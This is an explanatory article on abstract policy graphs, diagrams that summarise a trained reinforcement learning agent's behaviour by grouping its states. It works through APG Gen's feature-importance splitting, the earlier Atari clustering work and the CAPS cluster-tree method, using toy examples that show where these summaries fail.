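# Abstract policy graphs: summarising a reinforcement learning agent by grouping its states

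## What is an abstract policy graph, and what is it for?

An abstract policy graph is a diagram that summarises how a trained reinforcement learning agent behaves. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Each node of the graph stands for a group of situations that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows an action and how often it leads from one group to another. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced the name and the definition in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers have since changed the grouping method and added descriptions in words. The graph lets people who supervise, debug or rely on an agent follow what it does over a whole task without interpreting the neural network that computes its choices.

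### An agent with four items to make

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Topin and Veloso also include terminal states, at which the task ends, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

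PrereqWorld is a toy manufacturing task built to test the method, and its four-item version is small enough to work through by hand. The agent has to make item 1, which requires an item 3 and an item 4. Making item 3 uses up a separate item 4, and item 4 needs no ingredients. Making item 2 also consumes an item 3 and an item 4, but it doesn't contribute to the goal. A state has four binary features, one for each item, so 0011 means that the agent holds only items 3 and 4. Item 1 exists in eight of the sixteen states, and the task is over in those. The agent has four actions, one for making each item. An action has no effect if the agent already holds the item or lacks an ingredient for it. Each step brings a reward of −1, except the step that finishes the task, which brings 0.

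A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is deterministic if the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic if the agent picks its action at random according to set probabilities. The best policy here is deterministic. Starting with nothing, the agent makes item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again because making item 3 used up the first one, and finally item 1.

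The state value is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ for the one after it, and E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. With γ = 1, the state 0000 has the value −3 and the state 0011 has the value 0. The action value Q(s, a) is nearly the same quantity, except that the agent takes action a first and returns to its policy afterwards. In 0011, making item 1 has the value 0. Making item 2 has the value −4, because the step costs 1, wastes both ingredients and leaves the agent with three more unfinished steps ahead of it. Most training algorithms estimate one of these two functions on the way to a policy, so the estimates are generally at hand once training ends.

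### One decision or the whole policy

Much of the work on explaining neural networks explains a single output at a time. For an agent that plays a video game, the explanation is often a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that most influenced the current choice. For the item-making agent in state 0011, the equivalent would be a note that items 3 and 4 mattered to its decision and item 2 did not.

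Even when such a note is correct, a supervisor may still not understand what the agent is doing. The agent makes item 4 in both state 0000 and state 0010. In 0000 the new item is raw material for item 3, while in 0010 it is the last missing part of item 1, and a supervisor can see the difference only from the later actions. Topin and Veloso argue that explaining one state at a time doesn't give a supervisor enough information to decide whether to trust an agent, because it leaves out what the agent will do next and gives no view of its overall competence. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, add that a summary of the policy can cover many regions of the state space before the agent has taken any action.

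*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they aim to explain a policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a particular action. It places abstract policy graphs in the policy group, among the surrogate models. A surrogate is a second, readable model that imitates an opaque one, so it can misrepresent the original.

### From grounded states to abstract states

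Topin and Veloso start from a function l(s) that assigns each state of the original environment, which they call a grounded state, to an abstract state. An abstract state is a set of grounded states, and it becomes one node of the graph. People need some kind of grouping to be able to read the graph. Without it, a single episode of 100 steps could need 100 nodes, as Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) point out in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*.

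The four-item agent's states are easy to group by hand. Item 2 never changes what the agent does, so the eight unfinished states form four pairs.

| Abstract state | Grounded states | Action | Leads to | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0000, 0100 | make item 4 | B | −3 |
| B | 0001, 0101 | make item 3 | C | −2 |
| C | 0010, 0110 | make item 4 | D | −1 |
| D | 0011, 0111 | make item 1 | finished | 0 |

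The graph is a line of four nodes leading to a fifth for the finished task, and every arrow has probability 1. If each ingredient instead had a 10% chance of remaining after use, making item 3 in state B would lead to C with probability 0.9 and straight to D with probability 0.1. The graph would then have two arrows out of B, labelled with those probabilities.

Topin and Veloso list several uses for such a graph. A person can find the routes the agent takes most often, check whether it ever goes round in a loop, and use the arrows from any node to predict the next actions and their probabilities. The groups also show which features don't affect the agent's behaviour, such as item 2 here. In an eight-item version of the task, one node of their graph covers exactly the states in which the agent holds items 2 and 3, and there the agent makes item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the ingredients of item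 1 in that version, so an operator who knows the production rules can confirm that the agent has learned this one.

The arrows form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Unlike a Markov decision process, the chain has no choice of actions in each state, because the policy already determines the action. For example, the graph of the four-item agent has no arrow for making item 2 in state D, even though the environment allows it. Topin and Veloso contrast this with older work on state abstraction, which usually builds a smaller decision process before or during training for an agent to learn in. An abstract policy graph is built after training and describes one policy. A differently trained agent in the same environment would need its own graph, possibly with other groups. If it went out of its way to collect item 2, the pairs in the table would have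 to be split.

### When do two states belong together?

States A and C in the table share an action, and yet they are separate nodes. The reason lies in the standard that Topin and Veloso set for a group, which is that its members should be interchangeable under the agent's policy. Two grounded states s and s′ meet the standard if the agent's expected actions agree now and at every later step:

Pr(agent takes a, t steps after s) ≈ Pr(agent takes a, t steps after s′), for every action a and every t = 0, 1, 2, …

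The agent makes item 4 at t = 0 whether it starts from A or C. At t = 1, it makes item 3 if it started from A and item 1 if it started from C.

When neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, each state has exactly one future, and interchangeable states produce the same sequence of actions. The chain is then an exact account of the agent. Chance weakens this guarantee because the condition compares actions one step at a time. For example, an agent might go forward first from either of two states. From the first state, it then turns left twice or right twice, with equal probability. From the second, it turns left then right, or right then left, also with equal probability. At both turns, left and right each have a probability of one half from either state, so the two states pass the test even though they never produce the same sequence of actions.

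Topin and Veloso handle such differences by setting the probability on each arrow to the average over the grounded states in the node it leaves. This average applies to a state drawn at random from that node but may not be accurate for any particular one. To forecast several steps ahead, they also assume that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. This assumption fails if the agent always enters a node at the same few states when it comes from a particular neighbour, and the forecast then becomes less accurate. They accept this error to keep the graph small.

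The larger difficulty is finding interchangeable states. A direct test requires an expectation over all the states the agent might reach from each candidate at every future step. Topin and Veloso note that this often takes a lot of computation and requires known transitions for every state. Usually only a sample of recorded steps is available. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly. A fifteen-item PrereqWorld has 16,384 unfinished states, which make about 134 million pairs.

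Practical methods therefore use a substitute. Topin and Veloso use the state value, which averages over the future under the agent's own policy and is usually available from training. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar outcomes, so the agent probably treats them similarly. There are exceptions. In a corridor, the states two steps to the left and two steps to the right of the exit can have the same value, but the agent takes opposite actions in them.

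### The Atari forerunner

The idea of explaining an agent through groups of its states predates the term "abstract policy graph". In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate action values directly from the screen of an Atari game. Grouping screens by their appearance would not have worked. In Seaquest, a submarine game, only a few pixels show whether the player has picked up a diver, which determines whether the player refills the oxygen or loses a life on surfacing.

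The researchers grouped states by how the network processes them. They let a trained agent play, collected 120,000 game states, and recorded the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer for each state. This layer comes just before the network outputs its action values. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, a standard compression method, and then applied t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a map so that similar points tend to end up close together. States that the network processes in similar ways formed visible clumps.

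They did the rest by hand, and the last of the five steps in their published method is "Analyze manually". For each game they wrote code to extract features from the screen. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, these were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether a tunnel ran through the wall. They coloured and filtered the map by these features, marked out and numbered clusters, and drew arrows to show how the agent moved between them.

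The maps showed how the agents played. The Breakout agent first dug a tunnel on the left side of the wall, staying within three clusters until the tunnel was open. It then moved to other clusters, in which it kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. The Pacman agent collected the four bonus bricks in a set order, starting at the bottom left. The Seaquest map exposed a failure. The agent had separate clusters for states with a collected diver, but divers did not raise its value estimates. It sometimes shot at them as if they were enemies, and it never collected more than two of the six needed for the large bonus. It scored around 5,000, compared with roughly 100,000 for human experts. A list of influential pixels for one frame would hardly have shown such patterns, because they extend over an entire game.

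These maps had clusters and arrows but no probabilities. The same three researchers added probabilities in a workshop paper that year, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016). They called reading the maps by hand "a tedious process" and replaced it with an algorithm that sorted the points into 20 clusters. The algorithm used each point's map position and estimated value, and also considered which states came just before and after it in play. Each cluster became a node, and each observed rate of movement between clusters became a weighted arrow. They state that their model covers only the process that the agent's policy induces, a restriction that Topin and Veloso later adopted.

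One Breakout node had a single main exit, and the average of its screens clearly showed the ball digging the left tunnel. Others had many exits and a blurred average image, which suggests that the cluster mixed several kinds of situation. The average image was the only description of each node, which works for a video game but not for an agent whose state is a list of sensor readings. Ben Zrihem and colleagues presented this as work in progress on two games, with most of the quantitative comparison still to do.

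### Two choices that separate the methods

Every later method needs a way to group the states. Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, starts from large sets of states and splits them on whichever feature has the highest importance score. CAPS, by McCalmon and colleagues, builds a tree of clusters and lets the user pick the level of detail.

The methods also differ in when they need a vocabulary, the set of features or statements used to describe states. APG Gen needs a list of yes-or-no features from the start, because it splits groups using one feature at a time. These splits also provide each group's description. Apart from an initial division by action, two states can end up in different groups only if some feature on the list differs between them. McCalmon and colleagues first cluster the states, together with the agent's actions and value estimates. They then match the clusters to statements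 written by a user, with a labelling procedure that builds on work by Hayes and Shah from 2017. They object that the approach of Zahavy and colleagues requires heavy manual feature engineering and knowledge of the environment. Clustering first avoids that work when grouping states, but someone still has to write the statements, and a cluster may not fit any of them well.

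## How does a feature-importance score turn recorded behaviour into a graph?

APG Gen takes a trained policy, an estimate of the state value, and a record of steps taken in the environment. It sorts the recorded states into groups, turns each group into a node, and counts how often the agent moved from one group to another. To sort the states, it scores each feature by how much the state value varies with it. In the four-item task, among the states in which the agent makes item 4, item 2 scores zero, while item 3 scores high because an agent that already holds it is two steps closer to finishing.

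### How the score works

The score is the Feature Importance Ranking Measure (FIRM). Zien, Krämer and colleagues designed it in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009) to show which features matter to a trained model of any kind. It needs only a function that assigns a number to each input. For that function, they used the output of a model, such as a classifier of DNA sequences. Topin and Veloso use the state value instead, and compute the score within one group of states at a time.

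FIRM averages the function separately for each value of the feature and measures how far apart the averages lie. Formally, the score is the standard deviation of these averages, weighted by how often each feature value occurs. For a feature that can only be 0 or 1, the formula is short:

score = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here q₀ is the average state value in the group when the feature is 0, and q₁ is the average when it is 1. The weights p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states with each feature value.

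The formula follows from the definition. The average over the group is p₀q₀ + p₁q₁. The distance from this average to q₀ is p₁(q₀ − q₁), and the distance to q₁ is p₀(q₀ − q₁) in the other direction. Squaring these distances, weighting them by p₀ and p₁, and adding them gives a variance of p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)². The size of the score is the square root of this variance. The score has the same sign as q₀ − q₁, so a negative score means the value is higher when the feature is 1.

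For example, suppose a group has ten states. The agent lacks a key in eight of them, where the average value is −6, and holds the key in the other two, where the average is −1. The key's score is (−6 + 1) · √(0.8 · 0.2) = −5 · 0.4 = −2.

Zien and colleagues show that a binary feature's score doesn't depend on how the feature is coded, so 0 and 1 give the same result as −1 and +1. The score scales with the function, so if a designer multiplies every reward by ten, every score becomes ten times larger, but the ranking of the features stays the same.

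A feature can also score highly just because it tends to accompany an important one. Zien and colleagues give the example of a linear model that has two almost identical inputs but uses only the first, with weight w. The first input scores w and the second scores ρw, where ρ is the correlation between them. They count this as a strength, because training can pick one of two such inputs arbitrarily. In a policy graph, however, the second input's score can be misleading. If the only recorded states in which the agent makes item 4 were 0000 and 0110, items 2 and 3 would have equal scores. APG Gen could then split the group on item 2, which has no effect on what the agent does.

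### Why state value, and why binary features?

The state value can replace a direct test of whether states are interchangeable because it averages over the agent's future. However, it adds up rewards and ignores which actions earned them. Topin and Veloso connect it to grouping by arguing that if a set mixes states from two groups that should be separate, at least one feature should have a high score in that set, because the agent treats the groups differently. If no feature does, they conclude that the states belong together. They add that another function could serve in place of the state value.

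APG Gen uses binary features because they make splitting simple. Once it has split a group by whether the agent holds item 3, that feature is constant within each new group and scores zero there, so neither group needs to be split on it again. A feature with many values could need several splits, and APG Gen would have to choose where to make each one.

Many environments have states that aren't binary, so a user has to convert them to binary features first. Zien and colleagues describe some standard ways to do this. A category such as colour becomes one yes-or-no feature for each colour. An ordered quantity becomes one feature for each possible value, recording whether the quantity is below that value. For a continuous quantity such as speed, a feature can record whether it exceeds a chosen threshold.

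APG Gen uses these binary features only to group recorded steps. The policy and value function still receive the original state, so the agent doesn't need retraining. However, the user's thresholds limit the graph, because APG Gen cannot separate two states with the same action and the same binary features.

### From recorded steps to groups

Each recorded step contains a starting state, an action, a reward, the next state, and a flag that marks whether the task ended. Such records are usually left over from training. APG Gen processes them as follows:

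1. It discards every step whose action differs from the one the present policy would take in that state.
2. It sorts the remaining steps into groups by action.
3. It computes the score of every feature in every group.
4. It finds the largest score, ignoring the sign, and splits that group on that feature. It then recomputes the scores in the two halves.
5. It repeats the fourth step until no score in any group exceeds a threshold, ε.

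The discarding matters because an agent changes its policy many times during training, and the graph should describe only the final policy. This step also limits the method to deterministic policies, the only kind Topin and Veloso consider in the paper, because a stochastic policy has no single action to compare with the record.

Sorting by action prevents some of the errors that the state value would cause. For example, the corridor states on opposite sides of the exit start in different groups even though their values are equal.

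Splitting one group does not affect the scores in another, so the order in which APG Gen handles the groups does not change the final result. The order of the features within a group can matter, because APG Gen greedily takes the best split available at each point without checking whether a different one would lead to better groups later. Topin and Veloso suspect that this causes the occasional errors in their tests of which features matter.

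### Arrows and the end of the task

After the splitting stops, APG Gen builds a table that lists the group of each starting state. For each step in a group, it looks up the group of the next state and adds 1/n to the probability on the arrow to that group, where n is the number of steps in the original group. If a group contains 20 steps, of which 15 lead to group X and 5 to group Y, the arrows have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

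Steps that end the task lead to an extra terminal node. This node has an arrow to itself with probability 1, because the probabilities out of every node in a Markov chain must add up to 1. In a task that never ends, no other node has an arrow to it.

All the steps in a node share an action, so Topin and Veloso write the action beside the node. McCalmon and colleagues reused this procedure for CAPS but put the actions on the arrows, so a graph can show a stochastic policy that takes several actions from the same node.

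### Running time

In the worst case, the whole procedure takes time of order |F|² · samples, where |F| is the number of binary features and "samples" is the number of recorded steps. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly quadruples the worst-case time.

Computing the scores for a group takes work proportional to the number of features times the number of steps in the group, which accounts for one factor of |F|. APG Gen goes through the group once, evaluates the state value of each starting state, and updates a running count and total for every feature that is 0 in that state. It can then derive p₁ and q₁ from these figures and the overall average.

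The other factor comes from repeated splitting. Each split fixes one more feature in the two new groups. A step can therefore go through at most |F| splits, and after each split APG Gen computes |F| scores for the step's new group.

In a fifteen-item PrereqWorld with one step for each unfinished state, |F|² · samples is about 3.7 million, far below the 134 million pairs a direct test would have to compare. Topin and Veloso also point out that any method that uses all the recorded steps must read each one, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to their number.

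### The four-item agent at two thresholds

Topin and Veloso define the four-item PrereqWorld in full but don't show a graph for it, so the results below come from applying their definitions by hand. The sample has one step from each of the eight unfinished states, and the agent doesn't keep ingredients after using them. Sorting the steps by action gives three groups.

| Action | Starting states | State values |
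|---|---|---|
| make item 4 | 0000, 0100, 0010, 0110 | −3, −3, −1, −1 |
| make item 3 | 0001, 0101 | −2, −2 |
| make item 1 | 0011, 0111 | 0, 0 |

In the group for making item 4, the average value is −3 without item 3 and −1 with it. Each case covers half of the group, so item 3 scores (−3 + 1) · ½ = −1, an absolute value of 1. Item 2 scores zero, because the average is −2 with or without it. Items 1 and 4 also score zero, because they are absent from all four states. The published pseudocode would divide zero by zero for such features, so a programmer has to add a check. The value is constant in each of the other groups, so every feature scores zero there.

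The outcome now depends on ε, which Topin and Veloso set to the smallest difference in action value between the best and second-best actions. In every state of this task, the second-best action has no effect and wastes one step, so its value is 1 lower than the best action's. They use ε = 1 for PrereqWorld in general, which fits their rule only if ties don't count. When an agent can make two ingredients in either order, two actions are equally good and the smallest difference is 0.

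APG Gen continues only while some score exceeds ε. Here ε is 1, and a score of 1 does not exceed it, so the algorithm stops without making any splits. The graph has three nodes plus a terminal node. From the node for making item 4, one arrow leads to making item 3 and another to making item 1, each with probability 1/2. Making item 3 always leads back to making item 4, and making item 1 always ends the task.

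The task and the policy are both deterministic, but the two arrows with probability 1/2 make the agent's behaviour look random. The graph also has a loop between making item 4 and making item 3. Starting from the node for making item 4, the chain goes round this loop at least twice with probability 1/4, though the real agent never goes round it more than once. Topin and Veloso list checking for loops as one use of these graphs, so an operator could easily draw the wrong conclusion from this one.

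With any ε below 1, APG Gen splits the group on item 3, separating 0000 and 0100 from 0010 and 0110. Every remaining score is then zero. The resulting graph is the chain of four nodes that a person would draw by hand, followed by the terminal node.

This clean outcome depends on exact values. Topin and Veloso computed theirs with value iteration, which finds them when the rules of the task are known. A neural network's estimates would contain errors. If the network estimated −3.0 for 0000 and −2.9 for 0100, item 2 would score 0.05 in that pair, and an ε of 0.01 would produce a pointless split. A user therefore needs to set ε above the errors in the estimates but below the differences that matter.

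The outcome also depends on the sample, even when the agent stays the same. Suppose the record comes from many complete episodes, each starting from a random unfinished state. Every episode passes through a state in which the agent holds only item 3, or item 3 and the useless item 2, unless it starts with both item 3 and item 4. Only episodes that start with neither item pass through 0000 or 0100. In the group for making item 4, steps with item 3 then outnumber steps without it by three to one. The score falls to 2 · √(¼ · ¾), or about 0.87, so an ε of 0.9 would no longer separate the two kinds of step. The arrows out of the merged node would have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4.

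### What the threshold guarantees

Topin and Veloso interpret a binary feature's score as the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1. They conclude that once no score exceeds ε, changing any one feature is not expected to change the value by more than ε.

The formula doesn't make ε a limit on the expected change in value. The factor √(p₀ · p₁) is at most 1/2, which it reaches when the feature divides the group evenly, so the score is never more than half of the difference between the two averages. In the group for making item 4, switching item 3 changes the value by 2 in every state, but the score is 1. APG Gen therefore stops there at ε = 1, even though the expected change is twice ε.

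Zien and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the average value as a function of the feature, and interpret the score as how much the line rises over one standard deviation of the feature. For a feature coded as 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p₀ · p₁), so a switch from 0 to 1 covers at least two standard deviations.

The shortfall grows when a feature is rare.

| Share of states with the feature | Difference in average value that gives a score of ε |
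|---|---|
| 50% | 2ε |
| 10% | 3.3ε |
| 1% | about 10ε |

At ε = 1, a fault present in 1% of the recorded states could add ten steps to the task without causing a split. The faulty states would stay in the same node as normal states, and the node's description wouldn't include the fault. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to find rare problems.

A user could avoid the shortfall by comparing q₀ − q₁ with ε directly. In the four-item task the difference is 2, so APG Gen would split the group at ε = 1 and produce the exact chain. But the average for a rare feature may come from only a few states, so errors in those states' values would cause more unnecessary splits.

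Topin and Veloso report that forecasts were consistently correct in deterministic tasks with fifteen items, which is hard to reconcile with the four-item result. The size of the tasks may explain part of the discrepancy, because they chose tasks that take around 30 steps on average, so many items probably change the value by much more than 2.

### Differences that the score misses

Even with a lower ε, states that the agent treats differently can have a score of exactly zero. This can happen when two features matter only in combination. Suppose an imperfectly trained robot always tries to fasten a bolt with whatever nut it holds. One feature records whether the bolt is metric, and another whether the nut is. The value is 0 if they match, because the task ends at once, and −4 if they don't, because the robot fails and needs several more steps.

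| Bolt metric? | Nut metric? | State value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one recorded step from each state, the average value is −2 whether or not the bolt is metric, and whether or not the nut is. Both features therefore score zero, and APG Gen never splits the group, however small ε is. Yet changing either feature in any of the four states changes the value by 4. This contradicts the argument that when states in a group have different futures, at least one feature must have a high score. The graph would show one node from which the robot finishes half of the time, without showing that the outcome depends on the combination of bolt and nut.

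An uneven sample could reveal the difference by chance. If the state where neither part is metric appeared twice, the bolt feature would score about 0.33. With a lower threshold, APG Gen would split on it, and the nut feature would then score about 2 or slightly less in each half. Adding a feature for whether the two parts match is more reliable, and that feature scores 2 in the balanced sample. Zien and colleagues allow features that combine several inputs, and scored pairs of variables in one experiment. However, the user has to think of the right combination or include every pair, which means 105 pairs for fifteen features.

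States can also have the same value and the same present action but different futures. Suppose a delivery robot goes down a corridor to a junction, then turns left or right depending on the label on its parcel. The two destinations are equally far away and equally rewarding. In the corridor, the robot moves forward and the value is the same whichever label the parcel has. The label therefore scores zero, and states with different labels share the same nodes until the robot turns. The graph shows a fifty-fifty choice at the junction, although the label fully determines which way the robot turns.

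The opposite error is also possible. If some parcels earn a larger reward but all go to the same room, the value differs even though the robot's actions are the same. APG Gen would then split the corridor into two parallel routes, making the graph larger without adding information about the robot's behaviour.

Bisimulation is a stricter test of similarity. Two states are bisimilar if each action brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this condition into a distance between states. Castro (2019) notes in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that such metrics take a lot of computation and normally need a table of all the states. The paper introduces a version tied to a particular policy and two ways to approximate bisimulation metrics in large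 deterministic environments. One uses sampling, and the other trains a model that can also handle continuous states.

A metric of this kind would separate a state with a reward of −3 now and −1 on the next step from a state with −1 now and −3 on the next, even though both have a value of −4. The usual form would also separate the two parcels, because it compares states action by action, and a left turn at the junction earns the reward for one parcel but not for the other. The version tied to a policy would not separate them, because it compares only the rewards and next states that follow from the agent's own choices, and the routes to the two rooms are mirror images with the same rewards. Both forms measure the distance between two states, but FIRM needs a number for each state, so APG Gen could not use either without adaptation.

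A more direct solution for the parcels would be to apply FIRM to a forecast of the agent's actions, such as the probability that the robot turns left at the next junction. That probability is 1 for one label and 0 for the other, so the label would score 1/2 if the two kinds of parcel were equally common. This method would need either records that follow the agent for several steps or a model of the environment, and the user would have to decide which future actions to include.

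### Describing a node by its features

As APG Gen splits the groups, it can keep a list of the features it used to create each node. Topin and Veloso use this list to describe the node. A state in the sample belongs to the node if and only if the policy takes the node's action there and the state has the node's value for every listed feature. In the exact four-item chain, one node contains the states in which the agent makes item 4 and lacks item 3, and another contains those in which it makes item 4 and holds item 3.

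The APG Gen paper also draws a stronger conclusion, that the agent ignores changes in any feature that is not on the list. The four-item agent is a counterexample. Its list for state 0000 contains only item 3, but adding item 4, which gives state 0001, causes the agent to make item 3 instead of item 4. Item 4 is missing from the list because APG Gen had already sorted the states by action, and none of the states in this group contained item 4. To find out whether a feature matters, a supervisor therefore has to change it and run the policy again, as well as consult the list.

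The nodes for making item 3 and item 1 have no listed features because APG Gen never had to split their groups. Each description amounts to "the states in which the agent makes this item", which doesn't explain when the agent makes it. Explaining that requires another check, for features that have the same value in all of a node's states. For the item 1 node, this check would find that the agent always holds items 3 and 4. In their eight-item example, Topin and Veloso describe the node for making item 1 by its two ingredients, which seems to need the same check. An agent that makes item 1 only when it can would hold both ingredients in every state of the initial group, so APG Gen would have no reason to split on either.

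### Forecasting several steps ahead

To forecast the agent's actions, a user starts at the node for the current state and follows the arrows. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities on its arrows, and the probability of being at a node after n steps is the sum over all n-step routes that lead there. In matrix form, these probabilities are bₙ = b₀Tⁿ, where T contains the arrow probabilities and b₀ is 1 at the starting node and 0 elsewhere.

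This calculation assumes that the next node depends only on the current node (the Markov assumption). The merged graph of the four-item agent shows how this assumption can fail. The forecast from 0000 with ε = 1 is as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Forecast from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | make item 4 | make item 4 |
| 2 | make item 3 | make item 3 (½) or make item 1 (½) |
| 3 | make item 4 | make item 4 (½) or already finished (½) |
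| 4 | make item 1 | make item 3 (¼), make item 1 (¼) or already finished (½) |

The forecast is wrong at the second step because the node mixes two kinds of state, and the arrows average over both. The Markov assumption causes a further error at the fourth step. When the agent returns to the node after making item 3, it always holds item 3, so it must make item 1 right after item 4. The graph doesn't record where the agent came from, so it gives the same even odds as before.

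Grouping states causes no such errors exactly when the grouping is lumpable, meaning that all the states in a node have the same probability of moving to each node. The nodes then form a Markov chain, whichever state the agent starts from. The merged node doesn't meet this condition, because the agent moves to the node for making item 3 with probability 1 from 0000 and probability 0 from 0010. The exact chain of four nodes does meet it. With enough recorded steps, a user can check a finished graph by comparing how often the different states in a node lead to each of its neighbours.

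Even a lumpable grouping can give poor forecasts if the sample is small. If each ingredient has a 10% chance of remaining after use, the agent sometimes skips straight from making item 3 to making item 1. The node for making item 3 contains two states. With one recorded step from each, APG Gen can only estimate the probability of a skip as 0, 1/2 or 1. There is an 81% chance that neither step is a skip, in which case the graph has no arrow for it. Topin and Veloso say their longer forecasts gradually lose accuracy because they use averages from the sample, and they consider the Markov assumption reasonable for their tasks.

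### Steps that lead outside the sample

APG Gen finds the end of each arrow by looking up the next state in its table, but the table lists only states from which it has a recorded step. A next state can be missing because the recording stopped there, or because APG Gen discarded every recorded step from it for using an action that the present policy would not take. Topin and Veloso's published pseudocode has no instruction for this case. This matters in practice because the samples in two of their tests were only half the size of the set of unfinished states.

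The simplest response is to ignore the step. Suppose the four-item sample has no step from 0001. The step from 0000 then leads to an unknown state, while the step from 0100 leads to the node for making item 3 as before. If a programmer skips the unknown state but still divides by two, the probabilities out of the node add up to only 1/2, and the graph is no longer a valid Markov chain. Dividing by the number of known next states corrects the total, but it assumes that the missing steps would have gone to the same places as the others, which is true here but may not be elsewhere.

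It is better to place the missing state using the "if and only if" description. The programmer looks up the policy's action in 0001, which is to make item 3, and then follows any splits in that group. There are none, so 0001 goes in the node for making item 3. This needs only the policy and the binary features, which are both available. The placement is still a guess, because the description is exact only for states in the sample. An unseen state may combine features in a way that would have caused another split if APG Gen had included it.

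## How does a cluster tree give summaries at several levels of detail?

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) groups recorded steps without the yes-or-no features that APG Gen needs. Its clustering method produces a tree, which can be cut near the root to give a few large groups or lower down to give many small ones. A user can therefore draw several graphs of the same agent, from coarse to fine.

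### Why CAPS drops the importance score

Mountain Car, a standard test task, shows the difficulty with binary features. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Accelerating right the whole way won't get it there, so it has to go part of the way up the left slope first to build momentum. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or not accelerate, and its state is two continuous numbers, position and velocity. To use APG Gen, a user would have to choose thresholds for both numbers before knowing where the agent changes its behaviour. A clustering method can use the numbers directly and determine the boundaries from them.

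The agent in the published Mountain Car graph also has a stochastic policy, so at the bottom of the valley it sometimes accelerates left, sometimes right and sometimes not at all. APG Gen handles only deterministic policies. McCalmon and colleagues add that graphs in Topin and Veloso's style can quickly become too large when the policy is stochastic or the environment is big.

One weakness of clustering is that similar states may not have similar futures. McCalmon and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring states don't always share an action or a value, which is why CAPS clusters on actions and value estimates as well as states.

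### What CAPS records

CAPS runs the trained agent for fewer than 500 timesteps, which can come from several episodes. For each step it stores five items:

(s, a, v(s), H(π(s)), s′)

Here s is the state, a the action, v(s) the estimated state value and s′ the next state. H(π(s)) is the policy entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is in that state:

H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s), summed over the actions a

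π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and it is highest if all actions are equally likely. For a deterministic policy, CAPS stores the gap between the highest and lowest action values instead. It uses these numbers later to mark critical states, in which the choice of action matters much.

The sample is small. An example command in the instructions for McCalmon and colleagues' code records only three Mountain Car episodes. If a situation comes up once in 500 steps on average, a sample of 500 independent steps would miss it 37% of the time. Steps from one episode resemble each other, so the real chance of missing it is usually higher.

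The graph for Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, has no node for a fallen pole. McCalmon and colleagues correctly take this to mean that the agent did not fail during the recorded steps. An agent that drops the pole once in a hundred episodes could easily produce the same graph.

### How artificial points reveal clusters

A decision tree normally classifies labelled data through a series of cuts, each on a single feature, but recorded steps have no labels to predict. CAPS uses CLTree, an algorithm from *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction* (Liu, Xia and Yu, 2000) that works on unlabelled data. CLTree gives every real data point the same label, then assumes a second class of artificial points spread evenly over the whole space. A tree that separates the two classes also separates the crowded regions from the empty ones.

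According to *FIND IT*, a paper on another clustering method, CLTree picks the cut that best separates the two classes, then repeats this within each half until the tree is complete. The full tree usually has too many regions, so CLTree then prunes and merges them. *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011) says that CLTree judges a cut by a purity measure adapted to this problem, which compares the densities of the regions.

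For example, suppose 20 recorded positions lie between 0 and 10, half below 2 and half above 8. Adding 20 artificial points spread evenly over the same range gives these counts.

| Position | Recorded points | Artificial points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 to 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 4 |

A cut at 5 would be useless because each side would have 10 points of each kind, the same mixture as before. A cut at 2 leaves 10 real and 4 artificial points on the left (71% real), and 10 real and 16 artificial points on the right (38% real). A second cut at 8 separates the empty middle from the other cluster. CLTree therefore tends to cut at the edge of a cluster, where the density changes.

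With more features, each cluster is a box, bounded by a range on every feature the tree has cut. Christodoulou (2012) lists these box-shaped descriptions among the algorithm's benefits in *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction*, a blog post that presents an independent implementation and takes its title from the original paper. In Mountain Car, a box might cover positions in the upper part of the left slope and small leftward velocities.

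The artificial points fill the same range as the data, so changing a feature's units rescales both and leaves the cuts in the corresponding places. With distance-based methods such as k-means, switching a feature from metres to centimetres could change the clusters.

### Density is not the same as behaviour

CLTree searches for gaps in the recorded data, but these don't always coincide with changes in what the agent does. Suppose a robot moves down a corridor at a steady speed and switches on its lamp halfway. Its recorded positions are evenly spread, so there is no gap at the halfway point where CLTree could cut. If the action is one of the inputs, with "lamp off" coded as 0 and "lamp on" as 1, the real points lie at the two ends of that scale, and CLTree can cut in the empty space between them.

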